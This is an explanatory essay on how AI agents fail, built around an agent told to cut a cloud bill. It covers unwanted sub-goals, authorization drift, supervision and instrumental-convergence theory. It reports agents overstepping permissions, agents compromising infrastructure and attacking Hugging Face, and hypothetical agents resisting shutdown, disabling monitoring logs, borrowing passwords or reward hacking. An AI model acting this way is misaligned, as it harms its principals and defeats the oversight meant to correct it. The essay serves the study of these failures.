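# How AI Agents Fail: Unspecified Sub-goals, Actions Faster Than Supervision, and Compounding Errors

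## AI agents, their goals and their supervisors

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by running in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, receives the result, and chooses again. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent keeps working, sometimes for hours, and can search the web, edit files, run programs, send messages and spend money. Programmers adopted agents early, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool use in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models.

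An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation whose goal it pursues. Its supervisor is the person or software that can check the agent and stop it. Giving an agent a goal instead of a list of instructions saves the principal work, but it also creates three ways for the agent to fail. The agent can adopt a sub-goal that its principal never stated and would reject. It can act faster than a supervisor can notice, understand and stop what it is doing. It can also make a small mistake that goes undetected, and the damage grows as later actions build on it.

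Suppose a company tells an agent on a Friday evening to cut its cloud bill by 20% before Monday. The agent has a staff engineer's access, so it can list the computers and storage the company rents, check their prices and switch them off. It could decide to delete the backups, because they cost money and nobody has opened them for months. It could delete hundreds of storage volumes (the rented equivalent of hard disks) before anyone checks on Saturday morning. Or it could misread a label early on, mistake a customer database for leftover test data, and plan the rest of the weekend's savings around that error. These failures don't require malice or even much incompetence, and a contractor with the same access and one-line instruction could cause them too, though more slowly.

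### The loop, step by step

Here is what happens, mechanically, once the company has typed its request.

1. Software around the model puts the goal into a block of text, together with a description of the available tools: one command that lists volumes, one that reads prices, one that deletes.
2. The model reads this text and produces more text. Some of it may be reasoning (storage is the largest item on the bill). Some of it is a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool: list every volume with its monthly cost.
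3. The software recognises the request and runs the command. This is the tool call.
4. The provider's system returns a result, say a table of volumes and prices, and the software adds the table to the end of the text.
5. The model reads the text again, now longer, and produces its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a final report instead of a request, when a limit on time or money runs out, or when somebody stops it.

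A step is one action and the result the agent observes. The model itself only produces text. The surrounding software acts on that text in the cloud account, for example by deleting a volume.

Engineers call this software the harness, or scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, defines the harness to include the control loop, the sealed-off environment where tools run, the memory, the logic for retrying after errors, and the management of any further agents. It reserves the word "agent" for the part that decides the next action. The looser usage, in which "agent" means the model and harness together, works better for questions of supervision because the two act on the world only in combination.

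Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects an agent's ability. Chen and colleagues hold that it often sets the limit, and that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, points the other way. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default harnesses with two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The choice of harness did not greatly change the 50% time horizon of the two models tested, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes half the time. The result is limited because METR's tasks ran with no human input, whereas people mostly use the commercial products interactively and check in often. Whatever its effect on ability, the harness matters a great deal for control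 because it contains the permission checks, logs and off switch.

The trajectory is the full record of the steps in one run. In the cloud example, it would hold every listing, deletion and error message, in order. The final result alone can mislead, because a bill that has fallen by 21% looks like success even if the backups are gone. Chen and colleagues find that researchers are turning to the trajectory as their unit of analysis because a single pass or fail carries less and less information as the task gets longer.

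However, the agent may not be able to see its whole trajectory. A model can read only so much text at once, so on a long run the harness may summarise or discard older steps. The summary could then keep the agent's misreading of a label but omit the table needed to correct it.

A principal can run several loops at once. An agent can also start other agents, each with its own loop, such as one for storage, one for computing and one for databases. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on one research problem and shared their findings in a forum. They worked for 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each.

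This is now ordinary inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the top 1% of the company's own daily users regularly run more than 60 hours of agent work per day, which would mean seven or eight agents running at any moment of an eight-hour workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation as a whole ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human one. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company screens every action before it takes effect. That required more than a billion screening decisions that month, or more than 370 a second, a rate only software can keep up with.

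### Four traits that make a system more of an agent

A thermostat pursues a goal in a loop too, so the loop alone does not explain why these systems worry people. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and name four traits that raise it, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do so.
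- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers have designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

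Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system does all of this once given a topic, so the user no longer specifies which papers are relevant and may no longer be able to.

The cloud agent scores high on all four traits. The instruction "Cut the bill by 20%" sets a numerical target but leaves the method open. The delete command takes effect without a person carrying it out, and Sunday's deletions depend on what the agent concluded on Friday. Each of the three failures depends on some of these traits more than on others. An open method and a numerical target leave room for sub-goals that nobody asked for, direct impact removes the pause in which a person might object, and when decisions depend on earlier ones, an early mistake affects those that follow.

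Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which engineers usually take to mean the ability to operate for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous in that sense, but they affect only the product in front of them, and Chan and colleagues do not count them as having agency. Agency in their sense also differs from a bug, though compounding errors make this distinction slightly less clear. The misread label is a plain mistake that would do no harm in a chatbot's answer, but it becomes harmful because the system goes on to act on it.

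The word "principal" comes from economics, where principal-agent theory studies what happens when one party delegates a task to another that has different incentives and information, without dictating how to do the work. Some critics object that applying this language to software excuses people, since it makes a company's decision look like the machine's. Chan and colleagues share the concern but defend the language. They argue that people remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and that anyone who rules out agency in machines by definition will fail to notice when they are handing over control. That seems right for the cloud case, where the company set the agent's goal, gave it access and chose to run it over the weekend.

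### Where a supervisor can act

A supervisor has five points at which to act: writing the instruction, approving an action, watching the run, stopping it, and reviewing it afterwards.

The instruction takes the least effort of these. One more sentence ("leave all backups alone") would remove one of the dangers in the cloud example, but only if somebody thought of it on Friday. Approval comes later, when the agent proposes a specific action, and the harness holds the tool call until a person agrees to it. Claude Code works like this by default. Approval catches the unforeseen deletion if the person reads the request and can tell from it what the volume contains, but it requires a person's attention at every step.

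Watching means following an agent's steps as they happen without delaying them. This can be done by a person or by a monitor, an automated system that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. Stopping may mean interrupting one run or many. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a whole service that its training runs depended on. Review comes last and examines the agent's trajectory. It can improve the next instruction and lead to repairs if the agent's actions are reversible, but it can't restore a deleted storage volume that has no copy.

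An agent can bring the supervisor in as well, by stopping to ask a question.

People move between these points as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and next stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit that interpretation but don't measure how many interruptions came in time.

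The same study offers the best measurement of how long agents work unattended in ordinary use. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. These figures cover one product, and they measure uninterrupted work rather than strictly unattended work, since some users were surely watching the screen. Runs can also last much longer. In an experiment described in OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, the agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption to build a design tool from an empty code repository.

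These hours are elapsed time, whereas many of the better-known figures measure a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, cites a figure of this kind for the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, "at least" 16 hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports another, OpenAI's claim that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. An agent may finish such a task in a fraction of the time, which makes supervision harder, because during a lunch break it can make decisions that would take a person several hours.

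### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, raised this worry before AI agents existed, in a lecture in December 1959 that he published the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected what he saw as a common belief, that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that people can therefore always interfere with it. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it.

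Wiener argued that people may be able to work out what a machine is doing, but too late to stop it, as a driver may see a wall but hit it before he can brake. He also argued that human action depends on feedback, so an off switch is not enough if the operator does not know when to press it. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

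The other half of Wiener's argument concerns the machine's purpose. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a large stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. He added that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library. In both stories, someone chooses a goal badly and intervenes late. Wiener argued that if we cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, because its action is too fast and irrevocable, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

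"Cut the bill by 20%" is an imitation of that kind, because the company also wants its business to keep working. A modern language model has an advantage over Wiener's machines here, since it can often guess the unstated requirement, and a good one may well leave the backups alone without being told. But it can also guess wrong, and the delete command will still run if it does.

Wiener's conditional suggests either getting the purpose right or keeping the machine's actions slow and reversible enough to correct. Compounding error fits the conditional less well, because an agent may have exactly the purpose its principal intended and still be wrong about what one label means. Wiener came nearest to this problem when he observed that automation leaves the operator without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. The operator then has no reason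 to intervene when the machine makes a mistake at one of those stages.

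## When a sub-goal counts as unspecified

Every useful agent pursues intermediate aims, or sub-goals, that nobody gave it. An agent told to cut a company's cloud bill must first find out what the company rents, though the instruction doesn't mention an inventory. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that decides on its own to download a software library while solving a coding problem. Principals want their agents to pursue most sub-goals like these.

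So a missing instruction can't be what makes a sub-goal harmful. The harmful kind is an intermediate aim that the agent pursues and that its principal neither stated nor would accept on learning of it. "Unspecified sub-goal" is a slightly misleading name for this, since plenty of harmless aims go unstated too. Three questions pick it out:

1. Did the principal state the aim?
2. If not, does the aim follow from something the principal would accept?
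3. Would the principal endorse the aim on learning of it?

A stated aim is never an unspecified sub-goal, even if it is foolish. In Wiener's bottle factory example, the owner asked for maximum production and got it, so that aim was specified. If an aim is unstated, an agent can judge beforehand whether the instructions imply it, but whether it counts as unspecified ultimately depends on whether the person who gave the instructions endorses it.

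### What an instruction implies

Instructions always leave things out. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a complete instruction would have to list every constraint, rule and expectation, which is infeasible in ordinary language. Developers therefore build agents to fill the gaps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that supply missing details themselves while keeping their side effects under control.

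Some details missing from an instruction were never in the principal's head. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) observes that people often have to state a wish more exactly than they hold it. He illustrates this with a joke in which a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many.

Custom and policy settle much of what a request leaves unstated. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's authorization boundary as the set of operations that implicit professional norms and the policy of its environment permit. The boundary covers the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue. In the paper's example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record. The agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft,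 though nothing in the request implies those searches.

*OverAct* (2026) uses a stricter rule that counts any access to information beyond what the explicit request requires. Software can apply that rule without a judge, which suits a benchmark. The rule is too strict as a general definition, because an assistant would overstep just by checking an earlier email to get the tone right.

An instruction doesn't authorise a step just because the task can't be done without it. If the only way to save 20% is to delete the backups, the company would rather be told that 15% is the limit. In tests, overreach was usually unnecessary anyway. Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut, and in 86% of those they analysed, at least one run finished the job without crossing the boundary. When they checked 20 tasks by hand, however, they judged the permitted route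 feasible in only 70%.

### What the principal would endorse

The principal has to judge both the aim and the means without hindsight. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. Although they were all unimportant and she has lost nothing, she still has grounds for complaint because she asked only for suggestions.

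Zhang and colleagues base this on the law of agency, in which an agent acts subject to the principal's control. Testing only for damage would miss much of the problem, because 36.6% of the overstepping in their experiments occurred in tasks where it caused no direct safety or privacy harm.

By the same rule, a bad outcome that the agent couldn't have foreseen doesn't make a sub-goal unspecified. Suppose that on Friday an agent switches off a machine that every record describes as idle, and the machine turns out to run Monday's sales demonstration. The sub-goal was acceptable because the company would have approved it on Friday. A sub-goal that nothing in the instruction implied can also be acceptable if the company would endorse it, such as drafting a refund claim after noticing that the cloud provider has overcharged.

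### Where unwanted sub-goals come from

Planning is the most obvious source of unspecified sub-goals. An agent told to lower a bill may work out that storage is the largest item, that backups fill most of the storage, and that it should therefore delete the backups. Some sub-goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, would help with many different goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that rational agents will tend to pursue these sub-goals by default. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests it on agents that work at a command line.

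Other aims are habits from training. An agent whose training tasks always had a solution may keep searching for the last two points of savings when a person would have stopped and reported 18%. Summerfield and colleagues note that models also learn from text full of human schemes for deceiving people and gaining power, which a model could copy as it copies other complex strategies.

Drift happens during the run. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, defines it as a process in which the original goal is "gradually reinterpreted, weakened, or replaced". On Friday the cloud agent is cutting the bill by 20%. By Sunday, after summarizing its own notes several times, it is removing everything old, and it continues after reaching the target. Cao and colleagues use "authorization drift" differently, for any overstepping that arises within a run. In most of the cases they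 observed, agents collected too much data early on, which need not involve any change of goal.

An agent can also adopt another agent's aim. The storage agent writes in the shared notes that the team needs administrator rights, and the database agent starts trying to get them. Something similar happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. War on the Rocks, a defence and security outlet, reports that agents called their joint effort the "collective", and that some refused to take part in what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking".

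The source of a sub-goal can often be identified from the trajectory. If the agent planned the sub-goal, its written reasoning usually leads there from the instruction. A habit also appears in unrelated tasks, drift is absent from the early steps, and a borrowed aim appears soon after a message. None of these signs is conclusive, and the written reasoning is the weakest, since a model's account of its reasoning can differ from what produced the action. Jones and colleagues still use it as an imperfect proxy.

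### Three failures that look similar

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the designers of the score did not intend. If the company judges the agent by the total on its invoice, the agent could move some charges to a subsidiary's account, cutting the invoice by 20% without reducing spending. Deleting the backups, by contrast, lowers the invoice by saving real money. Reward hacking can overlap with pursuing an unspecified sub-goal, because the company would also reject the aim of hiding charges. But whether a sub-goal is unspecified depends on what the principal would accept, not on the score.

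In a prompt injection, an outsider pursues their own aim by planting an instruction in material the agent reads, such as a file name that tells it to erase a volume. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, gives tool results and quoted text no authority by default, so an agent that followed the rules would treat the file name only as information.

However, blocking attackers would not be enough to stop agents from overstepping their bounds. Zhang and colleagues ran 87 matched pairs of tasks, in which one version contained a malicious injection and the other involved some ordinary pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of the runs with an injection and 23.5% of the runs without one.

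A sub-goal is harder to classify when innocent text tempts the agent to adopt it. Cao and colleagues put remarks in their tool results that make an unauthorised next step seem natural but do not command it, and they count the result as the agent's own doing. That seems right, since a contractor who reads that the manager's mailbox holds more background has not been given permission to open it.

An agent that acts on a false belief can still have an acceptable goal. The cloud agent that mistakes a customer database for test data is trying to delete test data, which the company would be happy to have deleted. One way to tell whether the belief or the goal was at fault is to give the agent the missing fact. The belief was at fault if the agent leaves the volume alone once it learns what the volume holds, and the goal was at fault if it deletes the volume anyway.

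This check covers only facts about the world. An agent that misunderstands what its principal wants is pursuing the wrong aim, even if the mistake is innocent. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes every file. The *Model Spec* classes this as a misaligned goal, separate from execution errors, in which the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly. Jones and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They count clicking Delete instead of Save as a general mistake if the agent knew that the user wanted to keep the file. If an agent misreads a request about one account and changes a computer's login settings for everybody, they count that as a failure of aim.

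### Hard cases from the cloud bill

*Deleting unused backups.* The company didn't mention backups, but it would accept the removal of waste. However, even a good backup goes unused until somebody needs it, so whether the company would endorse the aim depends on how the agent chooses what to delete. If it removes duplicates that have passed the company's own retention date, the company would endorse the aim. If it removes whatever nobody has opened for months, it will eventually delete the only copy of something important, so the company wouldn't endorse the aim even if the first ten deletions were harmless.

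Suppose an agent can't get into a database account, so it messages an engineer and asks for her password. A contractor would ask for access, and the instruction plausibly implies doing so. But borrowing someone's personal password defeats the company's system for deciding who may do what, and most companies forbid it. The engineer's consent doesn't make it acceptable, because she isn't the principal and may have no right to lend her access. Having the password doesn't give the agent permission to use it either. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about files: an agent's ability to delete them does not grant it permission to do so. It would be acceptable for the agent to ask whoever is in charge of granting access.

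Switching off a logging service that costs money is a harder case, because it serves the stated goal directly and a human engineer might well propose it. The company would approve if the service records debugging messages from a retired application, but would object if a supervisor uses its records to monitor the agent. It would object whether the agent was trying to save money or escape notice, so the definition can be applied without knowing the agent's motive.

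The motive still matters for what the company does next. The company can investigate it by rerunning the task with a logging service that costs nothing. If the agent was only saving money, it should now leave the service running.

The company has never decided whether to close one of its test environments. The finance director, who gave the agent its instruction, would close it, but the head of engineering would refuse. The director might also change her mind within a few days.

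The question about endorsement has no answer yet in this case, and a ranking of authority helps only a little. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same level of authority, but neither manager has given an instruction about the test environment. Anthropic names several principals for its Claude models (itself, the businesses that build on them, and the end users), but those distinctions may not apply when two people in the same business disagree.

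Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real principals give inconsistent instructions, change their minds, and may respond to the way an agent frames a request. Their benchmark avoids this problem by simulating a user with a fixed intent. Dennett's beans example suggests that asking can also create the wish it was meant to discover. Once people have declared a preference, he notes, they gain an interest in getting exactly that. "May I pause some idle machines?" and "May I close the environment the engineers need on Monday?" could get opposite answers, even though they describe the same action. Until the company decides, closing the environment is neither an acceptable sub-goal nor an unspecified one, and an agent that goes ahead makes that decision for the company.

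### Whether "goal" is the right word

All of this attributes aims to a program that produces text, and Dennett's *True Believers* gives the standard defence of doing so. It describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. For example, someone taking this stance might predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. One of Dennett's rules is to attribute to the system a desire for whatever it believes to be the best means to its other ends, which amounts to a rule for attributing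 sub-goals.

Nobody can predict from the physics of the chips that the cloud agent will delete backups, and the design stance doesn't help because nobody designed the agent to do so. With the intentional stance, a supervisor can predict that the agent will look for another delete command if one is blocked. Dennett goes further and holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted this way, reliably and in quantity, is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he extends the category of intentional systems to anything that fits this description, "whatever its innards".

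The objection is that this is anthropomorphism. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) accepts that it is harmless to say a mail server "won't talk to the network", because no one takes the phrase literally. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that this safeguard is lost with language models, because their output is sophisticated enough that people can keep describing them in human terms long after the description has stopped being just a convenient shorthand.

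Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare some research on AI scheming with the ape-language projects of the 1970s. Observers were excited when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" at a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videos of another chimpanzee, Nim, and saw that the trainers had been cueing him without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer the simpler explanation where one will do. They criticise a study of chess-playing models that counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, when the model might just have played badly. They also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home.

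The actor comparison is an objection on Dennett's own terms, because a goal inferred from one staged scenario may be useless for predicting behavior outside it. This is a good reason to distrust conclusions from a single contrived prompt, but it applies less to the cloud agent, whose deletions are real whatever role the model is playing. Summerfield and colleagues themselves accept that agents form goals nobody gave them.

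Some philosophers hold that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents that goal, so successful prediction is not enough. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) searched for representations of goals inside language models.

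Researchers gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and examined its internal activity just before it began each one. They could read out the coming sub-task in plain English from 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The readout was right at least 90% of the time three tokens (word fragments) before the code for the sub-task began. When they transplanted the signal into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same sub-task there, in different code.

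Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that, as the model writes, it repeatedly works out what remains to do from the instructions and its own progress, rather than carrying the goal forward. If agents in general work like this, it could explain drift, because a summary that drops part of the instructions also changes the goal the model derives from them. However, the experiment tested only sub-goals stated in the prompt, and models of this size did not reliably hold to a goal when the researchers put obstacles in the way.

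The definition of an unspecified sub-goal assumes that the agent's steps are organised around an outcome, so that they change when circumstances do, and that there is a principal who could find out about the aim and object to it. It does not assume that the agent is conscious, that it knows the principal would object, or that it would pursue the same aim in another run. A single stray deletion doesn't meet the definition, but five attempts to delete the same backups by different methods probably do, once an investigator has ruled out ordinary explanations such as an ambiguous instruction or a fault in the harness that repeats commands.

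## Why planning and training produce unwanted sub-goals

Planning and habits from training can both give an agent aims that its principal would reject. The planning explanation is older and supported by theorems, but the theorems are proved for agents far more consistent than any that exist. The training explanation doesn't require that consistency. Companies reward models for completing tasks and seldom for stopping, so the models learn to keep going.

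### The argument from planning

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argues that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

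The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument the form that most later writers discuss. It can be set out in four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, which lies at least partly in the future. It chooses actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. A few things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
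3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise what these things are.
4. An agent tends to pursue whatever it recognises as raising its chance of success.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some sub-goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in operation, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their own reasoning, obtaining better technology, and acquiring resources.

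The argument applies even to a goal as ordinary as cutting a cloud bill. If someone switches the agent off on Saturday, it saves nothing on Sunday. If an engineer changes its instructions to exclude storage, it saves less. Administrator rights would let it delete more. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, keep its instructions unchanged and gain more access, even if it doesn't value its own survival or enjoy power.

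Bostrom qualified his claims about which sub-goals agents tend to pursue. Software can copy itself, so an agent may not care whether this particular copy keeps running, provided something with the same goal does. A cloud agent that expected a replacement to finish the job would have little reason to avoid shutdown. More intelligence isn't always worth the resources it takes. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. He also grants that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it or that face rivals of similar strength.

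A modest goal can still produce unwanted sub-goals. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to check the count again and again, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a downside or if it had something better to do. By the same reasoning, an agent that has cut the bill by 20% might keep cutting in case the provider has miscounted. This depends on the agent maximising the probability of success, whereas a person given the same job would consider it finished.

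### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the claim that some things are useful for most goals. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A Markov decision process has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy does better.

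Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it arrives at outcome A and stays there. If it goes right, it arrives at a junction where it can choose outcome B, C or D, and it stays at whichever it chooses. Nobody knows the agent's reward function, so we draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best one. Three of the four are to the right, so an agent that maximizes long-run reward goes right three times in four. If there were 99 outcomes to the right, it would go right 99 times in a hundred.

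The draws don't have to be independent. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards to the outcomes. In 6 of them the highest reward lands on A, and in the other 18 it lands on an outcome to the right. Turner and colleagues generalise this counting argument. Roughly, if the long-run possibilities after one action include a copy of those after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second.

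They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best result an agent can obtain from there. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (That this equals the chance of going right is a coincidence of the even spread.)

Shutdown resembles outcome A, because an agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

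The theorem assumes an agent that always acts optimally, can see the complete state of its environment, and faces a finite number of states. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about its next reward would have no preference at the fork, since each direction leads to one next state. The cloud agent falls between these two cases because its job ends on Monday. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour power, they count every function equally, although designers try to choose good ones. They acknowledge this and expect their main conclusions to extend to imperfect agents, but they don't prove it.

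Even for a perfect agent, power isn't always worth seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal only one time in three. Numbers like these arise when the more powerful state gives access to three outcomes and the other gives quicker access to two of them. Going through the more powerful state is then a detour unless the third outcome is the best. Similarly, administrator rights may be useful in general, but an agent that only needs to delete an expired volume would waste time applying for them.

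### What a goal leaves out

Even without seeking power, an agent can do damage if its goal leaves out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal mentions only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one means less of another.

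The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these amounts can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. The designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure than well-being. The table below uses illustrative starting values and assumes that no amount can fall below zero.

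| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's score | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Limit | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete goal works well at first, and the designer gets more of what they want as the score rises from 2 to 10. After that, the designer gets less while the score keeps rising, so someone watching only the score would not notice the problem. The tradeoff is worst in the last stage, which adds 0.14 to the score and takes away almost 2 from what the designer wanted.

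Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at some state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal has fallen to its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it to get more of something its goal includes, so the process wouldn't have settled yet.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which any fixed, incomplete goal eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause that much harm. A company that makes its backups impossible to delete, for instance, limits how far one of the attributes missing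 from its instruction can fall.

The instruction "Cut the bill by 20%" mentions only cost. Backups, logs and spare capacity all cost money, so an agent can sacrifice any of them for savings. However, the theorem assumes a robot that has no connection to the person's values beyond the goal it received and that pursues this goal without limit. A language model has learned something about what companies want from their backups, and its target stops at 20%. The theorem therefore shows the risk to things an agent doesn't take into account, but not how many things a particular language model leaves out.

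Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can keep gaining by revising the goal at regular intervals so that it always covers what matters most at the time. The guarantee holds only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. An agent that works through a weekend at machine speed may not meet the second condition.

### Whether useful means pursued

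Most criticism of the planning argument concerns its last step, which infers what an agent will pursue from what would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk. One might reply that such costs will be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply depends on an assumption about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

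Gallow then tests the claim with decision theory. He assigns an agent random desires about how the world might turn out and asks what it would be rational for the agent to do. In a one-off choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the rational one, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, those that leave less to chance are slightly more likely to be rational. In one example with three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He finds two further biases, one towards the agent keeping its present desires and one towards acts that lead to more choices. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better reasoning.

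His case for the bias towards more choices has the same structure as the fork. Each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, only one in ten agents with random desires will want the first one most, so the other nine will wait. Gallow accepts this arithmetic but denies that the bias amounts to a desire for power or survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Because playing leads to more possible choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, even though playing could kill it.

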